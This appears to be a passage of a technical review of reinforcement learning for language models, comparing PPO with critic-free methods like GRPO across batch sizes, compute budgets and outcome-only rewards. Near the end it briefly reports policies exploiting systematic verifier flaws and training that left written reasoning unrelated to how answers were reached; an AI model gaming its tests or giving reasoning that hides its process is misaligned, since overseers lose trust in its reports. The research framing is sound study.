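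They matched the number of trajectories between methods but not the total computation, so the group method could have generated more answers with the same hardware budget. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own comparisons.

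## When is PPO more efficient than critic-free training, and when is it less?

A critic makes each policy update less noisy, but so does sampling more trajectories. The more efficient method therefore depends on the batch size B, the number of trajectories per update. Most comparisons so far have used a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, published by Scale AI in November 2026, varied it from 4 to 65,536 across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually did better with small batches, and GRPO usually matched it with large ones.

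### Alignment and noise scale

Popular optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient, so the study compares only directions. It describes each method's gradient estimate by two numbers:

- The **alignment** c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The **noise scale** ν is the variance of the estimate from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

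Averaging over B trajectories divides the variance by B but leaves c unchanged. Noise makes the batch's estimate longer by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B), and on average adds nothing in the direction of the true gradient. The expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is therefore about

c/√(1 + ν/B)

At B = ν, this is 71% of c. As B grows, it approaches c but can't exceed it.

Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic reduces noise but adds bias, so it can lower both numbers. Subtracting a group mean shortens the average estimate without changing its direction, so Dr. GRPO has c = 1. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weights prompts unequally and can lower c.

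Suppose a heavily bootstrapped critic has c = 0.7 and ν = 500, a lightly bootstrapped one has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, and a group method has c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000. These numbers are invented. The expected cosines are:

| Batch size | Heavy bootstrapping | Light bootstrapping | Group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1,280 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 8,192 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
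| 65,536 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Setting two of the cosines equal gives the batch size at which the group method overtakes PPO:

B* = (c²_PPO ν_group − c²_group ν_PPO) / (c²_group − c²_PPO)

This is (0.49 × 2,000 − 0.9025 × 500)/(0.9025 − 0.49), or about 1,280, for the heavily bootstrapped critic and about 7,760 for the lightly bootstrapped one.

Scale AI's researchers tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum, where the policy swings a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a two-legged figure run. They estimated the true gradient from about two million trajectories and compared the predicted cosines with measured ones. The median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates always had lower alignment than the group method's. They had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce the noise.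 Nobody has tested the formula this way on language models, where AdamW and off-policy data also weaken the link between gradient direction and progress.

### How noise grows with trajectory length

The study also derives an upper limit on the noise for the plain REINFORCE estimate, R × S. Here S is the sum of one gradient vector per token. Given its prefix, each token's vector averages to zero, so the cross terms in ‖S‖² cancel on average. If each vector has an expected squared length of at most C, then E‖S‖² is at most CT for a trajectory of T tokens. The reward is between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it can't raise this limit. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient g and dividing by it gives

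ν ≤ CT/‖g‖² − 1

The upper limit on the variance grows in proportion to T only if, as trajectories get longer, C doesn't grow, g doesn't shrink, and the reward stays between 0 and 1. If rewards add up over the steps, the limit grows with T³. The derivation doesn't cover PPO's bootstrapped advantages or GRPO's group baseline, and the upper limit can grow even if the noise doesn't.

In the control tasks, it did grow. The table shows the measured noise scale of the group method:

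| Actions per episode | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When episodes became eight times as long, going from 25 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose by a factor of only 1.2 in Pendulum and 2.1 in HalfCheetah. These figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting the noise in answers of 10,000 tokens.

### Who leads at which batch size

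All methods in the training runs used IcePop's policy objective. PPO used a length-adaptive λ with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a larger α means less bootstrapping.

In the control tasks, the reward came only at the end of each episode, and each method made 5,000 updates with five random seeds. A method counted as leading if it outperformed the other by more than twice the standard error. The table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO (here without division by the standard deviation) led or tied with PPO.

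| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | Leads from 256 | Leads from 1,024 | Leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | Leads from 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | Leads from 4,096 | Ties at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
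| HalfCheetah | 200 | Ties from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

Longer episodes, the harder task, and lighter bootstrapping mostly moved the crossover to larger batches. PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, so in these tasks a critic used only as a baseline provided most of the benefit.

For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems for 800 updates. They used three seeds and allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For agents, they trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 updates to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per episode. The table gives average test scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

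| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
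| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

On mathematics, heavy bootstrapping helped at the smallest batch sizes but lowered scores by one to two points at the largest. Lightly bootstrapped PPO never fell clearly behind. GRPO had a further disadvantage with four answers per update because it split them into two groups of two, and groups that small often give no learning signal.

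The terminal results are less certain because each method had only one training run per batch size. The researchers scored each final model eight times, but this doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. At a batch size of 512, PPO with α = 1.5 led GRPO by 5.9 points on the test benchmarks but only 0.8 points on held-out tasks similar to those used in training.

### GPU-hours

At small budgets, PPO was also more efficient in computation. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 trajectories per update and α = 0.5 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against GRPO's 342. At 2,048 trajectories per update, all three methods tied, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less computation. If that difference in computation per trajectory is typical, a critic saves computation overall when it lets PPO reach the same score with more than 18 to 29% fewer trajectories.

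The gap between 91 GPU-hours for PPO and 342 for GRPO probably overstates the critic's benefit. The PPO figure leaves out pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours. Several PPO runs shared that critic, but a team that trains only once would need about 141 GPU-hours in total. Every run also stopped at 200 updates, so GRPO could reach a higher score only by using larger batches. With more updates, a GRPO run with 128 trajectories per update might have caught up with PPO in less than 342 GPU-hours.

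Generating trajectories took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours on the terminal tasks. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in *PEARL* when training an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Generation, including the agent's interaction with its environment, took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many processors as training. When generation takes this large a share, training a critic adds proportionally less to the total, and using fewer trajectories saves more.

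### Two earlier comparisons

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed early on that simple PPO could train a large model on long reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, set λ = 1, and used 128 prompts with 64 answers each per update. The critic began as a copy of the base model with a random output layer. It was not pretrained separately, and it received 12 updates for each policy update. In a separate comparison, the reward rose more slowly with λ = 0.95 than with λ = 1, and it fluctuated.

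Hu and colleagues' model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, against the 47.0% that DeepSeek reported for its critic-free run on the same base model. It also led by 0.6 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH and by 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results are practically ties, as one would expect with 8,192 answers per update and no bootstrapping. But they are weak evidence about the critic itself, because the training data differed and there was no matching GRPO run.

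The paper also reports needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but the run's 1,200 updates used about 9.8 million answers, nearly twice as many as the full R1-Zero run.

The critic had a much clearer advantage in classical control tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free methods on five tasks, using ten seeds and a million simulation steps per run. PPO did much better than the other methods on every task except CartPole, a short balancing task where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. The critic-free methods all did about equally well, so GRPO's normalisation gave it no advantage over subtracting a batch average.

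Several features of this comparison favoured PPO:

- Each GRPO update used about eight episodes, a batch size at which critics tend to help most.
- PPO updated after every 128 steps, while GRPO had to wait for whole episodes. In HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that allows about 980 rounds of updates for PPO and 125 for GRPO.
- The episodes in a group began from different states, as if each answer in a GRPO group were to a different prompt. This may be why groups of 8 did better than larger ones.
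- Most of the tasks gave rewards along the way, which a critic can use to judge individual actions.

GRPO did not learn HalfCheetah until de Oliveira and colleagues made later rewards count for less, which limits each action's credit to rewards from the next few steps. The result agrees with Scale AI's finding that critics help more when episodes are long and batches are small, but we can't infer from it how large the critic's advantage would be for language models.

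### How far can batches grow?

If large batches remove PPO's lead, it matters how much time they take. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this at Tencent on fixed hardware in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* A larger batch reaches a target score sooner only if it increases the number of answers processed per hour by a larger factor than the number of answers needed. Larger batches make generation more efficient because the processors must read all the model's weights for every new token, and more answers can share each read. But the time spent training on the answers grows roughly in proportion to their number.

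They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO until it scored about 77% on two years of AIME problems. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, except in the last row:

| Answers per update | Answers needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 196,610 | 14.7 |
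| 32,768 | 196,610 | 14.0 |
| 2,048, learning rate not raised | 204,800 | 16.9 |

The counts are coarse because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. Still, raising the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 answers cut training time by 29%, while larger batches made it longer. A team could therefore use batches well above the size at which GRPO caught up in Scale AI's experiments without needing more answers in total.

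Li and colleagues also trained a different model with PPO. It learned about equally well from each answer with batches of 256 to 2,048, but not with 4,096. Larger batches made the policy's gradients less noisy but had little effect on the critic's, so the best batch size may differ between the two.

The last row of the table is also relevant to Scale AI's results. Their language-model runs used the same policy learning rate at every batch size, while the square-root rule would have made it 32 times as high for batches of 4,096 answers as for batches of 4. If the rate was too high for the smallest batches, it probably hurt the noisier method more than PPO, and a lower rate could remove some of PPO's lead at those sizes.

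In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed sampling budget among prompts per update, answers per prompt and number of updates. The best number of answers per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off. This number reached 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time. It levelled off sooner on problems the model almost never solved, because larger groups of answers used too much of the budget on problems that remained unsolved.

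The same trend appeared with PPO, which doesn't need groups for its baseline, so sampling more answers per prompt must have benefits beyond improving GRPO's baseline. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this spreads progress more evenly over the problems, since training on some problems can make the model worse at others. A critic's ability to learn from one answer per prompt may therefore be less useful when the budget is large.

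*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that changing the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 made almost no difference if the total batch stayed the same. This is consistent with the previous result, which came from a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048.

Their main concern was whether short runs predict long ones. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on critic-free training and fitted each run with the curve

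score = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

Here C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 with k = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.55 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.65 and C_mid = 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.31. After 16,000, the first scores 0.53 and the second 0.58.

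Like the second method, larger batches led to slower progress at first but a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues did not train any critics, so their curves can't show whether a critic changes the ceiling. Scale AI's language-model runs stopped after 200 or 800 updates, whereas the largest run of ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' recipe, made 7,400. PPO's early lead could grow, shrink or reverse in a run of that length.

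### Why earlier papers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from batch size and the choice of λ. SAO beat GRPO with batches of 128 long trajectories, and Scale AI also found an advantage for PPO in that setting. DeepSeek's PPO results depended heavily on λ, so researchers who test only the default of 0.95 can mistake the effects of heavy bootstrapping for a problem with the critic.

Unequal tuning can affect results more than the choice of method. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO with the settings recommended by VeRL, a popular training framework, and with settings found by an automatic search over the learning rate, clipping range, KL penalty and a few other choices. The search raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.6% to 73.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 75.9% to 79.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 81.2%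 to 82.9% for Qwen3-14B. PPO's largest lead in Scale AI's mathematics runs was 2.7 points, so tuning one method and leaving the other at default settings could produce a lead of that size for either one.

The clipping rule and numerical precision can also distort comparisons between PPO and critic-free training. Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO came from masking. Ratio clipping made some of Qi and colleagues' PPO runs collapse, a failure that can be wrongly blamed on the critic. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling of their GRPO-like baseline from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference within their full recipe, so its benefit depends on the rest of the recipe.

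Papers also measure efficiency in different units. Counting updates favours large batches, and counting trajectories leaves out the compute used by the critic. GPU-hours include the critic but can leave out its pretraining and the time that processors spend waiting. Elapsed time depends on how fully a batch uses the hardware. In Tencent's PPO runs, going from 256 to 1,024 answers per update let the same machines generate 2.29 times as many answers per second. A critic that lets a team use smaller batches may therefore reduce the number of trajectories by more than it reduces elapsed time.

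### What to measure before choosing

A team can start by timing one update of each method at the batch size it expects to use, measuring generation, policy training and critic training separately. It can then calculate what percentage of trajectories the critic must save to make up for the time it adds. For agents, the calculation should also include the time spent running tools and test environments.

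The noise scale is fairly easy to estimate from the gradients of two independent halves of a batch. By the same reasoning as before, their cosine should be about 1/(1 + 2ν/B). If the cosine averages 0.2 over several batches of 1,024, then ν is about 2,050, and larger batches would still make the updates considerably more accurate. With GRPO, each group has to stay within one half to keep the halves independent.

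Alignment is harder to measure because both halves share any bias from the critic. One way to measure it is to freeze the policy and the critic, sample many trajectories, and compare the average gradient at the intended λ with the average at λ = 1, which has no bootstrapping bias. A low cosine similarity between the two would be a reason to raise λ before giving up on the critic.

These measurements don't replace a trial run, because a better gradient at one point in training may not lead to a better policy after hundreds of updates. The trial should use the same clipping rule, numerical precision and amount of tuning for both methods, with the learning rate retuned for each batch size and more than one seed. Plotting held-out scores against total GPU-hours, including critic pretraining, shows which method is ahead at the team's budget. If the planned run is much longer than the trial, the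 slopes at the end of the curves matter as much as the scores.

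## What can a single outcome score not teach?

Critic-free methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token starts the decisive step or is just a comma. The resulting updates are still correct on average, but they are noisy, and the noise becomes very large when a step has only a small effect. More sampling reduces the noise, but a score for the final result still can't distinguish sound reasoning from two mistakes that cancel out, and it can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes.

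### The noise cost of uniform credit

At some positions the choice of next token makes no difference, such as a choice between "so" and "therefore". The chance of success is the same whichever word the model picks, so both words have the same average advantage. The expected update is then zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. Each right answer raises the probability of the word it contains and each wrong answer lowers it, but over many answers these changes cancel. They don't cancel where the choice matters, because answers containing the better token are right more often.

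The number of answers this takes depends on how much the choice matters. Suppose the model chooses evenly between two steps and succeeds 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other. With n answers in total, the measured gap between the steps has a standard error of

√(2[q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)]/n)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two success rates. Here that is √(0.8/n), so the gap of 0.4 equals two standard errors after 20 answers. If the success rates are 42% and 38%, it takes about 2,400. The average success rate is 40% in both cases, but a gap one-tenth the size needs about 120 times as many answers. A perfect critic would show the difference in a single answer, by giving the better step +0.2 in the first case and +0.02 in the second.

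Rare steps need more answers too. If the model takes the 60% step only one time in ten, the 20 answers become about 64.

The model uses the same weights for every problem, so it doesn't have to train on the same one 2,400 times. If checking a solution by substitution helps slightly in thousands of problems, the evidence adds up across them, while the evidence for a step that matters in only one problem has to come from that problem.

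### At most one bit per answer

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score carries an average of 1 bit when the probability of success p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. At p = 0.01, nearly every score is a failure, which carries only 0.014 bits, while the rare success carries 6.6. Since the average is never more than 1 bit per score, the 5.3 million graded answers in R1-Zero's run supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 660 kilobytes.

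This limits the feedback from the verifier, but it doesn't by itself predict how fast a model learns. In both examples above, p is 0.4 and each score carries 0.97 bits. But only about 0.12 bits concern the choice between the two steps when their success rates are 60% and 20%, and about 0.0012 bits when they are 42% and 38%. The rest reflects everything else that happened in the answer.

A few bits can also improve a model a lot if it already has the skill and only needs to use it. Picking one habit out of a thousand takes about ten bits, whereas describing a new method of proof from scratch would take far more.

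### Which tokens matter?

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a solution barely change its chance of success. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, looked at individual tokens. They used a model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, to estimate how much information passes from the question to the answer through each token. They then blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to grade-school word problems and let the model continue:

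| Blocked tokens | Final answer changed | Right became wrong, or wrong right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and recurring variable names. These tokens carry information forward, but they aren't necessarily good choices to reward. A line break can be essential to the later text even if the model would always have written one there.

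Comparing a model before and after training gives more direct evidence about what training changes. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models solve 500 competition problems and checked which token the trained version would have ranked first at each position. Across four pairs of models, trained with GRPO or PPO, the top-ranked token differed at only 1 to 4% of positions. Nearly all of the new top-ranked tokens were already among the base model's five most likely, and the exceptions made up 0.01 to 0.12% of all positions. The changes came mostly where the base model was uncertain about the next token.

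Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Both models always picked their most likely token, so these replacements reproduced the trained model's text, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. The match therefore does not prove, as they claim, that the few changed tokens cause the whole gain.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test on 120 AIME problems. The base model sampled its tokens at random, except where its top choice differed from the trained model's, which was about 4% of positions. There it used the trained model's choice. GRPO had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the mixture reached 18.4%, or about 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. When the base model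 used its own top choice at those positions instead, accuracy was only 14.7%, so the gain didn't come just from sampling less randomly.

Four percent of an average 6,200-token answer is still about 250 tokens, and each one changes the text that follows. The results are consistent with most of the random updates from uniform credit canceling out, or at least staying too small to change the model's first choice, but they don't show which tokens the model learned from.

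### Is a score for every step much better in theory?

Process supervision, the alternative to outcome supervision, scores each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions it needs only modestly less data, though intuitively the saving should be large.

In their setting, each of H steps earns a reward, and the total for the trajectory is the sum. An outcome-supervised learner sees only the total. It can still fit a model of the individual rewards by choosing them so that their sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then hand these estimates to any method that needs step rewards. For a policy π, the resulting error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

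H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of trajectories, |𝓡| is the number of reward models under consideration, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some step in some state and how often the data contain that step in that state.

C refers to single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the best policy always takes the left option. Each left step appears in half the data, so C is 2. The complete best trajectory appears only about once in a million trajectories, but the learner can piece it together from parts of others.

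This works only if a step's reward doesn't depend on the steps before it, except through a state that many trajectories share. In text generation, the state is the whole prefix. Two answers that differ in their first word never share a state again, so covering the last step is as hard as covering the complete answer. In the same example, C can then be about a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

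The assumption that rewards add up also matters. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, confirmed that when they do, learning from outcomes adds only one factor of H to the number of trajectories needed. Getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, against a known minimum of order H³/ε² with step rewards. But a long calculation is often right only if every step is right, which makes the outcome a product of step scores instead of a sum. For that case, they prove that any method learning from a fixed dataset can need exponentially many trajectories, growing as 2^H, even when C is at most 2. The hard case resembles a combination lock that opens only when every digit is correct, where a score for each digit would reveal the code almost at once. With 20 steps, their bound requires more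 than 260,000 trajectories for even a modest guarantee.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found a similar split for learners that collect their own data. Outcome feedback is enough for efficient learning under a coverage condition, but on some problems with only two steps it needs exponentially more samples than step rewards do. The gap between outcome and step supervision therefore depends on the structure of the task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an intermediate gap for learning to check a chain of n steps, where step labels have an advantage of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

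Language models already put most of their probability on sensible steps, so training them is rarely like guessing the random digits of a lock. This is probably why outcome training works as well as it does. The lock comparison fits problems that the model almost never solves better.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Here is a fifth answer to "What is 17 × 24?": 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, and 350 + 58 = 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the verifier gives the answer a score of 1 and training makes both mistakes more likely.

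In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, using grade-school word problems. Final-answer feedback led to about as many right answers, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models to pick the best of 500 solutions to harder problems. Models trained on step labels picked better than models trained on outcomes, however much data they had. Part of the gap arose because final-answer checking had labelled solutions with faulty reasoning as correct when their final answers were right. Both studies predate today's models that reason at length, and the OpenAI study compared ways to choose among solutions, not ways to train the model that writes them.

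Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome training does improve reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and c the share of answers with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

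sound: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ  flawed: −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning on average.

Training can reinforce a flawed shortcut if it succeeds more often than the average answer. Suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and c = 0.5, so 60% of answers are right. Training will reinforce a shortcut that works 70% of the time until the overall success rate passes 70%, and then discourage it. But if the model slips so often in long, sound solutions that they succeed less often than the shortcut, the outcome score will keep favouring the shortcut.

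Wen and colleagues also repeated DAPO's training of Qwen2.5-32B and had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each solution was sound. The judge was a small reasoning model whose verdicts were sometimes inconsistent, so they had it check each solution several times. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps onward. On the easier training problems, though, nearly every final answer was correct after 180 steps, while a substantial share of the solutions still contained flaws. By then, most groups contained only correct answers, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from and the remaining flaws could persist.

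### Verifier errors and shortcuts

Verifiers make mistakes about final answers too. Random mistakes do limited harm. If a verifier accepts a share u of wrong answers and rejects a share w of right ones, regardless of what they contain, the expected score is

u + (1 − u − w)p

The gradient keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − u − w. With u = 0.05 and w = 0.1, that factor is 0.85, and distinguishing the steps with 60% and 20% success rates takes about 29 answers instead of 20.

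Systematic scoring errors are worse than random ones, because the policy can learn to exploit them. If the tests for a programming task never include a negative number, a program that crashes on negative numbers earns full reward every time. Taking more samples makes this flaw easier to find rather than averaging it out, and training will favor a trick that always passes over a legitimate method that passes 90% of the time. A wrong reference answer has a similar effect, since the policy earns the reward only by repeating the error. A matcher that rejects unusual notation is less serious, because the policy can learn to use the notation the matcher accepts.

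A model can also take a shortcut even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and tested whether its answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability barely changed, the reasoning had little influence.

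On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training than before. On 18, it ended up with almost no influence. In a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the written steps shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate results. The verifier correctly accepted the final answers, but the text no longer showed how the model got them. Training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better where the reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to follow.

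The reasoning did become reliably more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The models were small and could often solve the puzzles without writing anything down, so the result may not carry over to problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning. But it does show that an outcome score can rise without the reasoning becoming more useful to a reader.

### Does training find new solutions?

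Researchers disagree most about whether outcome training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a problem with success probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to about 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 51%.

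Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems with one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already find, and makes some others harder to reach. Six algorithms gave similar results, including PPO, whose critic didn't remove the problem.

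One possible objection is that a base model with many attempts may reach correct answers by lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On the much harder AIME, they found one for 5 of 6. Wen and colleagues came to a different view when they counted a correct answer only if their judge also approved the reasoning. By this measure, the DAPO model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts, but its advantage was small or absent on easier benchmarks.

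Much of the original evidence was also weaker than it looked. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested nine public models for a statistically reliable early lead and later loss. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and it failed once he corrected for testing several models. Three of the four models taken from Yue and colleagues' study failed even without the correction. But the models that failed may still have a small loss, because a test with 1,000 problems would usually miss it.

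Length limits distorted the comparison as well. With 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%. There was no crossing at that limit, but a reliable one appeared at 32,000 tokens. Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 problems that were new to the models:

| Trained model | Lead over base, 1 attempt | Lead over base, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
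| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Only the two smaller models had a reliable loss. Yang traced it to the 2 to 3% of problems where the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Most of the lost problems stayed unsolved even when the model was given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from. Once every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, a group baseline gives no signal that could help the model recover.

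Yang also trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In all four GRPO runs, it fell behind its base model at around 200 attempts and was still behind at 4,096. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout. The loss therefore occurs in some models trained on outcomes, but not in all of them.

Higher accuracy also doesn't have to come with this much loss of variety. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the mixture that borrowed 4% of its tokens kept most of the gain in accuracy and more of the base model's variety than the fully trained model did. It solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the fully trained model.

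Controlled tasks give the clearest evidence about new combinations of skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small model learned to reach target numbers with arithmetic. The training problems excluded all solutions of the form A/B + C and longer solutions built from it. The trained model still learned to use the form correctly. The base model could write the form but rarely did so on the right puzzles, even with heavy sampling.

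*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite in a model whose supervised training had covered only tasks with one level of composition. After training with any of four GRPO configurations, the model solved at most 1% of tasks with two levels, even with 64 attempts. Sampling 512 programs for each of 500 such tasks produced no correct program, so GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from the reinforcement learning problems. Training didn't restore performance on tasks that needed those skills. Practising the missing skills in isolation did little for longer tasks, but practising them in combination helped.

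These results are compatible. Outcome training can extend a way of combining skills to new cases if the model sometimes gets related problems right. If the model never does, the training has no successes to reinforce, as Davis and Recht's analysis also implies.

Whether the result counts as "new" depends partly on how many attempts one allows. Suppose a solution needs ten particular choices, and the base model makes each with probability 0.2. Every choice might be among the model's top five tokens, but it would make all ten only about once in ten million answers. Akgül and colleagues would say that training that makes this solution common has rearranged existing options, yet no practical amount of sampling from the base model would have found it.

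### Agent episodes

All of this is harder with agents, because their episodes are longer and partly take place outside the text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical episodes at 10 to 100 or more turns and often over 100,000 tokens. In one setup for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode and still received one score at the end.

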